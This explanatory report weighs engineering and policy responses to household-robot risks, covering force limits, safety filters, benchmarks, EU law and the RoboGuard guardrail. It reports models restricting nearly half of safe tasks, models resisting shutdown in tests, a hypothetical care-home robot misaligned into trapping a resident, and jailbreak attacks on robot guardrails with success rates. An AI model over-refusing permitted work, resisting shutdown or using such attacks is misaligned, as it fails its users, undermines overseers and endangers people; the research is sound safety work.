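People may work against a safeguard without malice. If a robot stops whenever a cat walks past, its owner may look up how to disable the sensor. So it's worth asking how annoying a safeguard is, as well as how hard it would be for a criminal to defeat.

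The extreme case is a maker with harmful aims. The maker decides which safeguards the robot has, so those safeguards can't be relied on to constrain the maker. Other engineers may still help potential victims protect themselves. Policy may fail too, since someone who strips out guardrails may be equally willing to break a law. But policy can act through people who don't share the maker's aims, such as parts suppliers, sellers and insurers.

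### Harms that a fix moves elsewhere

Critics of technological fixes worry more about who benefits from them than about whether they work. Johnston (2018), writing for engineers, argues that designers must consider people who gain nothing from the technology, including marginal groups and future generations, as well as customers, clients and funders. They should also consider how long a solution will last. The philosopher Arne Naess objected that popular enthusiasm for such fixes favours existing ways of life and makes problems look narrower than they are.

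Suppose a manufacturer reduces accidents by letting remote staff take control whenever its home robot can't determine what to do. Strangers can now see into the kitchen. The owner may have agreed to this, but visitors haven't. Weinberg warned about replacing one problem with another in this way, and anyone who recorded only the fall in accidents when sorting the risk would miss the new problem. One way to catch it is to fill in the description of the risk again for the robot with the safeguard, paying particular attention to who is harmed.

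Johnston also concludes that engineering solutions can't be enough for modern problems over the long term, because human goals are diverse and constantly changing. This is a reasonable general warning, but it is too broad to use as a test because it applies to every modern problem and so can't distinguish between them. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with eyeglasses, which Pielke cites as a fix that hardly anyone disputes after centuries of use.

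People sometimes disagree about what the problem is. Pielke uses the example of contraception, which some people see as a solution to unwanted pregnancy and others think enables immoral behaviour. Companion robots may divide people similarly. A redesign that made owners less distressed when a robot broke down would satisfy someone who worries about distress, but not someone who thinks lonely people should have human company.

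### Harm from a robot that works as intended

Perlo and colleagues' point about robots that work too well suggests a simple test. The test is whether the harm would remain if the robot always did exactly what its maker intended.

One test is to ask whether the harm would still occur if the robot had no faults. A wrist broken because of a faulty force sensor would not. A warehouse worker could still lose their job, and a more reliable robot would probably make that more likely. Repairing faults can't prevent a harm like this, so somebody has to change what the robot is for, how people use it, or what happens to those who lose out.

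The result depends on whose intention counts. A robot that shoves a visitor because its owner told it to is working as its owner intended, but perhaps not as its maker intended. Using the maker's intention is more practical because it sets the same standard for every robot in a production run, and the test for opposition already covers what owners want. But it means that a robot built for harmful purposes counts as working perfectly. The same can be true of a companion robot designed to be hard to stop using, or a cleaning robot designed to send video back for training.

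Engineering may still be able to address a harm that survives the test. For example, a maker could design a cleaning robot that keeps its video on the machine. The test only shows that this would mean changing the design rather than repairing a fault, and the maker may have had a reason for choosing the original design.

### Who gains from preventing the harm

If a failure puts customers off, the manufacturer has a reason to fix it even if no law requires it. PAISI sets aside the everyday failures of current robots for this reason. It expects the market to do less about rarer or subtler harms. It notes that chatbot providers haven't prevented many real harms, allegedly including psychosis and suicide. Buyers may demand more of a physical product, but its software can change at any time and it is often unclear who would be liable.

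Some harms also fall on people who aren't customers and so can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere. PAISI cites a 2026 news report about food delivery robots that shattered two bus shelters in Chicago within seven days. That damage affects bus riders whether or not they use the delivery service.

A small calculation, which is an illustration and doesn't come from PAISI, shows how engineering and policy can both change a company's decision. A manufacturer that cares only about money will add a safeguard if

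$$s \cdot \Delta p \cdot L > c$$

Here *c* is the safeguard's cost per robot, *Δp* is how much it lowers the chance of an accident, *L* is the loss an accident causes, and *s* is the share of that loss that reaches the manufacturer through lawsuits, recalls and lost sales. The safeguard has a net benefit for society whenever *Δp · L* is greater than *c*.

Suppose a safeguard costs $40 and prevents a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100,000 injury, which makes it worth $100 to society. If the manufacturer bears only a fifth of the loss, the safeguard is worth $20 to the manufacturer, who leaves it out. Either a liability rule that raised the manufacturer's share above two-fifths or research that brought the cost below $20 would change the decision. The research route roughly matches PAISI's argument that safety research would make it easier for companies to improve.

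Cheaper engineering helps much less if most of *c* is lost revenue. Getting a companion robot to encourage its owner to go out and see friends might take only a few lines of instructions, yet lose its maker a subscription. The calculation also depends on the manufacturer knowing the chance of an accident. Nobody knows that chance for a new kind of robot and a rare kind of injury, and a company that believes the risk is negligible will leave the safeguard out even if it would have to pay for all the harm.

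### Duties that someone can hold

The tests on working robots and on incentives indicate whether a risk needs policy, but they don't show that policy would succeed. A law has to make someone responsible for complying, and autonomous machines make that harder.

Rules for self-driving cars and drones assign responsibility in several ways. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, as Perlo and colleagues describe it, an authorised entity, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, takes on legal liability while the car is driving itself. German law still counts the human as the driver if the car may ask them to take over. For cars that need minimal human input, it makes the vehicle's "keeper" strictly liable for injuries, meaning liable even if they did nothing wrong. EU rules require every drone flight to have a remote pilot who takes responsibility for it.

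Perlo and colleagues doubt that the German approach accounts for all the manufacturers, software updaters, operators and owners involved with each vehicle. They also warn that the British roles were probably easier to create because motoring law already existed. Robots that help in care homes or classrooms have no similar body of law to build on. These are reasons to expect slow progress, but the British example shows that legislators can create a duty-holder where none was obvious.

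Liability is harder to assign for accidents that nobody foresaw. According to a policy brief on AI agents from interface, a European think tank, traditional liability standards depend on "reasonable care". If neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or could reasonably have foreseen it, it is unclear whether either of them, or anyone else, should be liable. Strict liability avoids this problem because it applies regardless of how much care anyone took. But Perlo and colleagues argue that relying heavily on product liability could deter companies from developing useful robots.

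Some risks arise without anyone being at fault. The test for whether policy can address them is whether someone has the authority and money to act. For example, if a thousand employers each lawfully replace a few workers with robots, a retraining programme needs a public body to run it and a source of funding.

### Checking compliance

A duty has little effect if nobody can tell whether it has been met. The US requires drones to broadcast their identity, location and altitude, so anyone with a receiver can check compliance. Compliance is harder to check in the EU, where national authorities often rely on drone pilots' own declarations that a flight poses little danger to people nearby.

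Much of what lawmakers would want from a general-purpose robot is closer to the declaration. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires such machines not to act beyond their "defined task and movement space". An inspector can apply this much more easily to a welding arm inside a fence than to a machine sold on the promise that it will attempt whatever its owner asks. Perlo and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect today's consumer-safety laboratories, which test materials and locking mechanisms, to evaluate these systems. Working out how to certify a learned controller is itself a hard technical problem, so a policy response may depend on engineering that doesn't exist yet.

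Records help after an accident. The Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, while the AI Act requires at least six months. Perlo and colleagues call this contradictory, though a company that kept everything for a year would seem to satisfy both. They have a stronger complaint about another clause in the regulation, which requires that it always be possible to correct a machine to keep it safe. The clause doesn't make clear whether that means intervening in a movement as it happens or sending out a software update later.

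Even a good inspection can go out of date. If the manufacturer updates the model in March, a certificate from February describes a version the robot no longer runs. Inspectors also differ in skill. Enforcement is a social technology of the kind *The uneven evolution of human know how* describes, so two countries with the same rules may get quite different results.

### Rules that arrive in time

Governance lag is the delay between the arrival of a technology and of rules that fit it. The Machinery Regulation, passed in 2023, updated legislation from 2006. Perlo and colleagues suggest that industry standards can provide some clarity until legislation and international agreements catch up. But companies can ignore a voluntary standard, and those with the least to gain from prevention are the most likely to do so.

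Regulating quickly also has risks. Perlo and colleagues find that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation already overlap in confusing ways, and they warn that new rules that ignore existing ones could make robots less safe.

A delay matters more when people cannot undo the harm. If a law on force limits comes three years late, some people will have suffered injuries it could have prevented, but it will still protect everyone afterwards. A late law on the control of large robot fleets may be useless if a fleet's owner has become too powerful for anyone to enforce it against them. This is an inference from PAISI's warning that such an owner would be hard to dislodge.

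Engineers may also have limited time, because according to PAISI the remaining obstacles to general-purpose robots could be overcome within years rather than decades. It also argues that robots with robust manual skills may arrive before other AI systems can do robotics research on their own, in which case nobody should count on those systems to solve the safety problems first. Both forecasts are uncertain. If they are roughly right, Weinberg's point about buying time applies here, and an imperfect safeguard is worth having while legislators work on a better rule.

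### What existing policy covers

In 2025, Perlo and colleagues reviewed civilian policy in the US, the EU and the UK and rated how well it covers each of their twelve risks for three technologies related to embodied AI. The table below groups the risks by whether they found a significant lack of policy or at least partial coverage. A rating of partial coverage means that the rules probably still need significant adjustment.

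| Risks | Classical robots | Self-driving cars | Virtual agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious harm, accidental harm, privacy, bias, accountability, trust and transparency | At least partial | At least partial | At least partial |
| Misinformation | At least partial | Significant lack | At least partial |
| Labour displacement, inequality, power concentration, attachment to robots, transformative effects on society | Significant lack | Significant lack | Significant lack |

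PAISI leaves inequality and power centralization out of the five risks it lists as especially amenable to technical solutions. Both are in the bottom row, so assigning them to policy means relying on an area where there is very little policy so far. Emotional dependency is also in the bottom row, though PAISI includes it among the five. The lack of rules makes an engineering response more valuable but no more likely to work.

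The ratings are for related technologies, and a rule that covers one of them may fit a household robot badly. For example, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, and lets people ask for a human to intervene. Perlo and colleagues find it unclear how anyone could use that right during a physical encounter with a robot.

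A gap in the table could also mean either that legislators have no workable measure or that they haven't tried. The review doesn't cover China, whose industry ministry has since proposed the switch for emotional mode, so at least one government thinks it can do something about attachment. The tests on duties, compliance and timing are better for judging whether a rule could work, while the table is better evidence of how much policy remains to be written.

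### The tests as a list

These questions apply to one precisely described risk at a time. A yes to any of questions 1 to 5 favours an engineering response. A yes to 6 or 7 suggests that the risk needs policy, and a yes to 8, 9 or 10 suggests that policy could work. Adding up the answers would be a mistake, because one no can outweigh several yeses. For example, a safeguard that is easy to measure is still of little use if any owner can delete it in a minute.

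1. Does a technical measure act on most of what causes the harm?
2. Could people who disagree about robots still agree on whether the measure had worked?
3. Do engineers have an established method to improve, or one that has already transferred from another field?
4. Would the measure keep working if the owner or the maker wanted it gone?
5. Does it avoid creating a new harm or moving the old one onto somebody else?
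6. Would the harm remain if the robot worked exactly as its maker intended?
7. Would the party best placed to prevent the harm lose by doing so?
8. Can a law name someone with the power to comply, or a public body with the authority and money to act?
9. Can an outsider check whether they have done what the law requires?
10. Could the rule take effect before the harm becomes hard to undo?

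## Accidental physical harm

PAISI's third risk covers failures of action safety, such as hitting someone too hard, and failures of decision safety, such as leaving a pan handle where a toddler can reach it. The tests give different results for the two. Engineers have decades of experience with force, speed and distance, but most benchmarks for a robot's choices have appeared since 2024.

### Limits on force, speed and distance

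*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes two ways to protect people who work beside a robot. Power and force limiting lets a moving robot touch a person as long as the energy it transfers stays below a threshold that depends on the body part. Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough away to stop before it touches anyone.

Both methods come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, took over part of it, as Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. For separation monitoring, the smallest permitted distance between person and robot is

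$$S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The first term is how far a person walks at speed *v_h* while the robot reacts (*T_r*) and brakes (*T_s*). The next two are how far the robot moves while reacting and while braking. *C* allows for a hand that reaches in before the sensor detects it, and the *Z* terms allow for errors in locating the person and the robot.

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives example values for a small arm: a person moving at 0.8 metres a second, a robot at 0.3, a reaction time of 0.08 seconds, a stopping time of 0.15 seconds, 8 centimetres for *C* and 2 for each *Z*. If the arm brakes evenly, the distance comes to about 35 centimetres. If the person instead walks at 1.6 metres a second, a speed commonly assumed in machine safety, the distance rises to about 53 centimetres.

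*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes factory cells where a laser scanner monitors two zones. The robot slows steadily as someone crosses the outer zone and stops when they enter the inner one.

These measures do well on the first three tests, for the same reasons as the force cut-off on a household robot's arm. They suit homes less well, because a robot can't stay 53 centimetres away from someone it is helping out of a chair. Alt and colleagues point out that most physical tasks require contact, and that current rules tend to put such work behind fences. Force limits are more useful in homes because they allow contact.

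### Filters that override a learned controller

A safety filter sits between the learned controller and the motors. The controller proposes a movement, and the filter changes it only as much as it must to prevent a collision. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, built one for vision-language-action models. Their software maps the surroundings with depth cameras and calculates a function *h* that is zero at the surface of every obstacle and positive in free space. In its basic form, the filter then solves

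$$\min_{v} \; \lVert v - v_{\text{nom}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h} \geq -\alpha h$$

where *v_nom* is the set of joint speeds the model asked for and *v* is the set the robot carries out. The condition limits how fast *h* may shrink, so the robot has to slow down as it nears an obstacle. In a simplified case where *h* is just the distance and *α* is 2 per second, the robot could approach at 1 metre a second from 50 centimetres away, but at only 20 centimetres a second from 10 centimetres away.

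Wilkinson and colleagues apply the condition to points all over the arm and to any object it is holding. On a simulated benchmark, a model called π0.5 avoided collisions 23.1 percent of the time on its own and 91.2 percent of the time with the filter. It also completed more tasks with the filter. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses the same technique to build the separation rule into the controller, by predicting how close the person and the robot would get while the robot brakes.

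The filter doesn't require retraining the model, and it runs faster than the model, so it can respond to someone who steps in halfway through a chunk of movements. But its guarantee holds only if the perception system doesn't underestimate the obstacles. If the depth cameras miss a glass door, the filter will treat it as free space.

Without a filter, a high success rate is weak evidence that a robot moves safely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models in two simulators against limits such as 200 newtons of contact force, a 15-degree tilt for a carried object and a 5-millimetre shift for anything the robot wasn't supposed to move. Fifteen models completed more than 90 percent of their tabletop tasks, but each broke at least one limit in 18 to 28 percent of its runs. In kitchen tasks, each model broke a limit in 38 to 56 percent of its successful runs.

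These figures are a reason to doubt that action safety is a solved problem for learned controllers, but they aren't injury rates. The simulated rooms had no people in them, and nudging a salt shaker by 6 millimetres counts as a violation. Training can help. Fan and colleagues used their safety labels to train one model, which raised its share of safe runs on one set of tasks from 85.0 to 90.8 percent.

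### Why cutting the power doesn't make a humanoid safe

An emergency stop cuts power to a factory arm, which brakes to a standstill, but a humanoid that loses power mid-step falls over, possibly onto someone. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), who work at Siemens, call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. Such a robot is safe only when standing still under power, so its safety depends on the software that keeps it balanced.

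In a test of how far existing safety methods reach, a Unitree G1 humanoid carried small cubes between two stations in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, a row of beams across the open side, detects anyone who enters. A safety-rated controller then sends a wireless stop command, and the robot stops and stays standing.

Ding and colleagues could assess every step up to that command with established methods, but not the robot's response, because the robot's onboard computer isn't safety-rated and no machinery standard covers how a legged robot stops. They therefore don't claim that the whole system is certifiable.

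Cutting the power makes a factory arm less dangerous, but it creates a new danger in a humanoid robot, which can fall over. A manufacturer can avoid this by mounting the arms on a wide wheeled base that stays upright without power, but the robot then can't climb stairs.

### What models understand about danger

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested decision safety with ASIMOV-2.0, a three-part benchmark.

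- **Text.** There are 319 scenarios based on US hospital injury reports. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the most likely injury, rate its severity and judge how a proposed action would change the risk.
- **Video.** There are 287 AI-generated clips, of which 94 show a realistic injury. The model has to spot the risk and identify the last moment when a robot could have intervened.
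- **Images.** There are 164 pictures, each paired with a physical limit such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm. The model has to point to objects it can handle without breaking the limit.

On average, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the right kind of injury in 92.3 percent of the written scenarios, but the top score for judging an action's effect was 74 percent. Claude's accuracy at recognising risks was 27 percent lower in video than in text, and GPT-5's was 40 percent lower. In the image tests, models broke the stated limit 38.6 to 75 percent of the time. Smaller models, which are easier to run on a robot, generally did worse.

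Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on just 200 examples of reasoning about limits, and it broke fewer limits than any of the major models with no significant loss of pointing accuracy. This is an encouraging sign that engineering can help, although the training examples came from the same process as the test. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) also criticises the ASIMOV videos for showing general hazards rather than the behaviour of robots.

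### What safety prompting costs

A model that can describe a danger may still plan badly. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen et al., 2025) places models in 161 simulated household scenarios containing 388 risks, many of which appear only once the robot starts work. For example, a robot asked to put an apple on a plate opens the cabinet and finds the plate dirty. The benchmark checks that each precaution comes at the right point, so the robot must wipe the plate before putting the apple on it.

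With a general reminder to consider hazards, GPT-4o completed 81.3 percent of tasks but only 33.8 percent safely. Lu and colleagues then told the models to list the risks before planning. Across all the models, the share of safety conditions met rose by 9.3 percent on average, and task success fell by 9.4 percent. (The individual scores in their table imply a somewhat larger average fall, of about 12 percentage points.)

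| Model and instruction | Tasks completed | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general reminder | 81.3% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to list risks first | 53.8% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o, given the exact safety conditions | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, general reminder | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to list risks first | 75.0% | 52.5% |

The trade-off between safety and overall success depends on the model. The prompt greatly reduced GPT-4o's overall success without increasing the number of tasks it completed safely, while Gemini gained 10 points in safe completion and lost less than 4 in overall success. GPT-4o recovered most of its lost performance when given the exact conditions, which supports Lu and colleagues' view that the main difficulty is detecting risks. But a manufacturer can't supply the exact conditions for every kitchen in advance.

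These models are old, but newer ones still often get such decisions wrong. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on 1,632 tasks. The model has to choose the right type of response, such as proceeding, refusing, asking a question or calling a human. It must also identify the risk and propose a workable next step. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got everything right in 56.1 percent of single-image tasks and 61.5 percent of tasks that unfold over several images.

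Most of its errors were on the side of caution. In the single-image tasks, it never agreed to a harmful request, and it went ahead without a needed safeguard in only 4.6 percent of the relevant cases. But it restricted 49.2 percent of the safe tasks, and owners may well disable a safeguard that interferes this often.

Training small models on 40,000 safety examples had a similar side effect. One model's score on single images rose from 20.8 to 44.6 percent, but it also more often handed tasks to a human when it could have recovered by itself. *CAPSafe* (2026) found that demonstrations of safe plans consistently helped models complete household tasks safely, while abstract guidelines helped only proprietary models.

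Tests of decision safety give mixed results. People can largely agree on what counts as success. In a blind check of *EmbodiSafety*, the majority vote of three outside experts matched the reference answer more than 90 percent of the time. Engineers have several methods that help, but no single measure addresses most of the cause, and more caution can make a robot less useful without making it safer. Nearly all the evidence comes from generated scenes or simulators. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that embodied benchmarks are concentrated in household simulators, so they show little about a real home with people moving through it.

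### Accident records

Self-driving cars provide the most useful accident data. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025, with human driving on ordinary streets in the same areas. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 92 percent fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt.

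The researchers worked for Waymo, which has an obvious interest in the result. But companies must report such crashes to US regulators, who publish the reports, so outsiders can check much of the data. The distance driven is too short to say much about deaths, since US drivers have only slightly more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

These figures show that a learned system can be safer than people at one well-defined job, but not that household robots will be. Alt and colleagues note that car safety centres on avoiding collisions, whereas a household robot has to touch things all day and has far more possible tasks and actions.

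The older record for industrial robots contains much less data. Layne (2023) identified 41 robot-related deaths at US workplaces between 1992 and 2017, most of them involving a stationary robot that struck a worker. The count can't be converted to a rate because it doesn't include hours worked near robots. Many of those robots also stood behind fences, which homes don't have.

Household robots lack both a long operating record and an obvious comparison group. A robot that lifts an elderly man out of bed could be compared with a professional carer, with his wife, or with leaving him to get up alone. The choice matters because homes are already dangerous. Jindal and colleagues cite a count of nearly a quarter of a million preventable deaths in the US in 2023, and report that more than half of such deaths typically happen in homes. A robot that caused some falls could still be worth having if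 it prevented more.

### A small failure rate across a large fleet

Without accident data, a rough calculation can show how much depends on the missing numbers. The values here are illustrative and describe no real product. Suppose each robot does 50 tasks a day, 0.1 percent of tasks fail, and 1 percent of failures harm someone:

$$50 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.0005 \text{ harmful events per robot per day}$$

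A single owner would see one harmful event in about five and a half years. A fleet of 100,000 robots, roughly the number of humanoids China expects to build in 2026, would have 50 such events a day, or about 18,000 a year.

| Change to one assumption | Harmful events a day |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| 10 tasks a day instead of 50 | 10 |
| 1 percent of tasks fail instead of 0.1 percent | 500 |
| 10 percent of failures are harmful instead of 1 percent | 500 |
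| 0.1 percent of failures are harmful instead of 1 percent | 5 |
| 1 million robots instead of 100,000 | 500 |

The estimate is proportional to each assumption, so errors multiply. If the number of tasks, the failure rate and the harmful share could each be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 1,350 a day. The harmful share is the hardest to estimate, partly because it depends on whether a bruise counts as harm.

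The calculation also leaves out harm from tasks that succeed, which *SafeVLA-Bench* suggests could be a serious omission. If one successful task in 10,000 hurt someone, that would add about 500 harmful events a day, ten times as many as the failures cause. A company that tracked only failed tasks would miss nearly all of the harmful events.

The number of harmful events could also rise well above the average of 50 a day. Robots that run the same model share its faults, so one bad update could raise the failure rate across the fleet at once. If the rate rose from 0.1 to 1 percent and nobody noticed for a week, the fleet would cause 3,500 harmful events that week instead of 350.

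### Standards for factories, homes and balancing robots

The current ISO 10218 (*Robotics*, 2025) applies to industrial robots and expressly excludes service robots in places open to the public and household consumer products. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots and is the nearest equivalent for homes.

Existing safety standards leave gaps for robots that balance actively, even in factories. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, ISO 13482 doesn't address industrial settings, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, should fill this gap. Novanta, which sells robot components and sits on the standard's working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year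 timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028.

ISO lists *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* as a committee draft, so its requirements could still change. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. If this scope stays the same, the only standard written for robots that balance actively will stop applying to a humanoid when it moves from a warehouse into a home.

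### Why no accepted method certifies a learned controller

Safety standards for machines limit how often a protective function may fail dangerously. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* reports that one way to meet the revised standard is to have fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 2.3 million hours. Ding and colleagues list the main inputs engineers use to calculate such rates, including how long components last, what share of faults the system detects by itself, and whether one event could disable two duplicate channels at once.

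That calculation doesn't account for the mistakes of a learned controller. A model can mistake drain cleaner for a soft drink even when all the robot's parts are working, and a second copy of the model would probably make the same mistake. How often this happens depends on what the robot encounters, which varies from home to home.

Testing could in principle replace the calculation. If harmful mistakes occur at random, showing with 95 percent confidence that their rate is below that limit takes about 6.8 million hours of operation without one (3 divided by the limit). A thousand robots running day and night would need about nine months. The result would apply only to the test conditions, and an update to the model could invalidate it.

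For now, a manufacturer can certify conventional protection around the model, such as a force cut-off or a laser scanner. The protection works whatever movement the model produces, so an inspector doesn't need to know why the model produced it. This is a good solution for action safety but not for decision safety, because no simple sensor can tell drain cleaner from lemonade. Even in action safety, a balancing robot's stop is hard to certify. Ding and colleagues cite research in which a neural network predicts whether a humanoid can still halt safely, but the network produces a probability, and certification requires a guarantee.

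### Machinery and liability law in the EU

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the old directive on January 20, 2027, and adds a high-risk category for safety functions that use AI, as AIplusInfo's *Introduction to Robot Safety Standards* notes. An outside body must assess machine-learning systems that perform these functions, such as a neural network that decides when to stop a robot arm. A robot with a learned controller and a conventional force limiter could fall outside the category, even if the controller makes all the decisions.

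The AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The later date is for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. For most of 2027, and possibly longer, new robots will therefore be subject to the Machinery Regulation but not to the AI Act's high-risk duties.

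The new Product Liability Directive may matter more for decision safety. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software as a product. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm. When technical complexity makes a defect extremely hard to prove, a court can presume one if the injured person shows that it is likely. This helps people who cannot find out why a neural network moved a robot's arm.

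Manufacturers also stay liable for defects that their later updates introduce. They can generally escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time was not enough for anyone to discover the defect, and a company might try this defence when a learned controller makes a strange mistake. It is uncertain how courts will treat it. Even so, the directive will probably shift more of the loss from accidents to manufacturers, which gives them a reason to add safeguards before inspectors know how to ask for them.

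### Where the two parts belong

Action safety is mainly an engineering problem. Force limits, separation monitoring and filters address the cause of harm, and policy can make them compulsory because an inspector can measure a force or a distance. The gap in policy is largest in homes, where the most detailed standard doesn't apply. Humanoids are an exception for now because engineers don't yet have a stop function they can certify. Until they do, it is safer to keep people out of the robots' reach.

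PAISI's case for engineering is weaker for decision safety but still reasonable, because training improves scores and a law can't make a robot notice a stool. But progress is uneven, and even the best models get only about 60 percent of benchmark decisions entirely right. Policy can't rely on certificates here, so it has to work through liability, mandatory accident reports and limits on which jobs a robot may do without supervision. Accident reports seem the most urgent, because the fleet calculation will remain guesswork without them.

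## Harmful goals from misuse or misalignment

A robot can pursue a harmful goal because a person gave it one, or because its training didn't instil what people want. PAISI lists these as separate risks and places both among the five that seem especially amenable to engineering. Both can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a robot in a care home keeps moving a resident's walking frame out of her reach. A relative who wants her to stay in her room may have told it to, or the developer may have rewarded it for reducing falls, and it learned to do so by keeping residents from getting up.

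Taking the relative out of the story removes the harm in the first case, which is misuse, but changes nothing in the second, which is misalignment. Misuse also has two forms. A stranger who breaks in over the network has no right to command the robot, so the manufacturer can try to lock him out. The relative may be someone the robot is supposed to obey. (A maker who intends harm from the start is a separate risk.)

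Some cases fall between misuse and misalignment. An owner who retrains a model for an innocent purpose can weaken its safeguards by accident. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, warn that a model that keeps learning after release could drift into unsafe behaviour. A malicious user might feed it bad data, or new learning might erase some of its safety training.

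There is much more evidence for misuse than for misalignment. Barez reports that researchers have already bypassed the safeguards on several robots driven by language models and got them to do hazardous things. On misalignment, PAISI points out that home robots will have long interactions with people, like the conversation in the Gemini lawsuit, and will presumably need a long-term memory of them. In some tests, models have resisted being shut down, even while controlling a physical robot, perhaps because training had rewarded them for finishing tasks, which would be a milder version of the care-home case.

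### Why a list of forbidden requests isn't enough

A chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb no matter who asks, but a robot can't rely on a similar rule for pouring hot water, because the same movement is harmless over a mug and dangerous over someone's hand. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues therefore argue in *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, April 2026) that robots need layered guardrails that take context into account.

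Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) summarises three recommendations for developers: give the model clear written rules, add checks at several stages of the system, and train on data that includes information about safety. The rules and the training both act on the model, so someone who gets past the model may get past both, and the checks have to work when that happens.

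### A guardrail that turns written rules into checks

In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) built and tested a check of this kind, called RoboGuard. It sits between a large language model (LLM) that plans the robot's actions and the software that carries them out.

1. Before the robot starts work, a designer writes some general rules and describes what the robot can do. The experiments used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas.
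2. As the robot moves around, it updates a map of the regions it can reach and the objects and people in them.
3. A second language model reads the rules and the map, and reasons step by step about what each rule means in this place. If the map shows a person in region 4, for example, the rule against harm might become "never drive into region 4". Users can't send messages to this second model, so a malicious instruction doesn't reach it directly.
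4. The second model writes its conclusions in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must happen, what must never happen and in what order. RoboGuard joins them into a single requirement:

$$\phi_{\text{safe}} = \phi^{(1)} \wedge \phi^{(2)} \wedge \dots \wedge \phi^{(n)}$$

5. Conventional software, with no language model in it, compares the proposed plan with this requirement. If the plan complies, the robot carries it out. If it doesn't, RoboGuard substitutes behaviour that does.

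Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the last step always produces a plan that satisfies the requirement. The proof doesn't cover whether the requirement is the right one, so the failures in their tests came from the third step. Some tests, for example, depended on recognising that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

Researchers tried ten wordings of each of seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit or secretly watching someone. They tested each wording in three types of simulated surroundings, which made 210 trials for each kind of attack.

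| Type of attempt | Succeeded without RoboGuard | Succeeded with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Open request for something harmful | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Attack prepared against the unguarded robot | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Attack adapted to the guardrail, seeing only its inputs and outputs | not applicable | 2.5% |
| Attack adapted with full view of the guardrail and the map | not applicable | 5.2% |

Even the best-informed attackers succeeded only about 11 times in 210 against RoboGuard. On a real wheeled robot, the attacks succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it, but that test used only 35 harmful prompts. A guardrail that failed 8 percent of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of no failures in 35 independent trials, and these trials were not fully independent because the prompts were rewordings of the same seven behaviours.

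The robot completed all ten safe tasks both with and without RoboGuard, but those tasks involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas, so they were unlikely to trigger the guardrail. A harder test would include safe requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as bringing a knife to a cook. The best model on *EmbodiSafety* restricted almost half of the safe tasks it received, which suggests that tests on plainly harmless tasks can understate how much useful work a guardrail blocks.

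RoboGuard is also limited to checking plans made of distinct steps, such as "go to the kitchen". A VLA that turns an instruction straight into movements may never produce such a plan. In a robot that splits the work between a high-level and a low-level model, RoboGuard could check the high-level model's plans, but the low-level model's movements would still need a filter. Ravichandran and colleagues add that a badly compromised map would make the guardrail fail, so the robot's perception needs separate protection.

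### Keeping the checks independent of the model

Kim and colleagues propose a broader design in which monitors send risk assessments to two gates. A decision gate checks each plan before the robot commits to it, and can reject the plan or request clarification from the user. An action gate adjusts or blocks individual motor commands. Every plan and command must go through the gates, regardless of the goal of the model that produced it.

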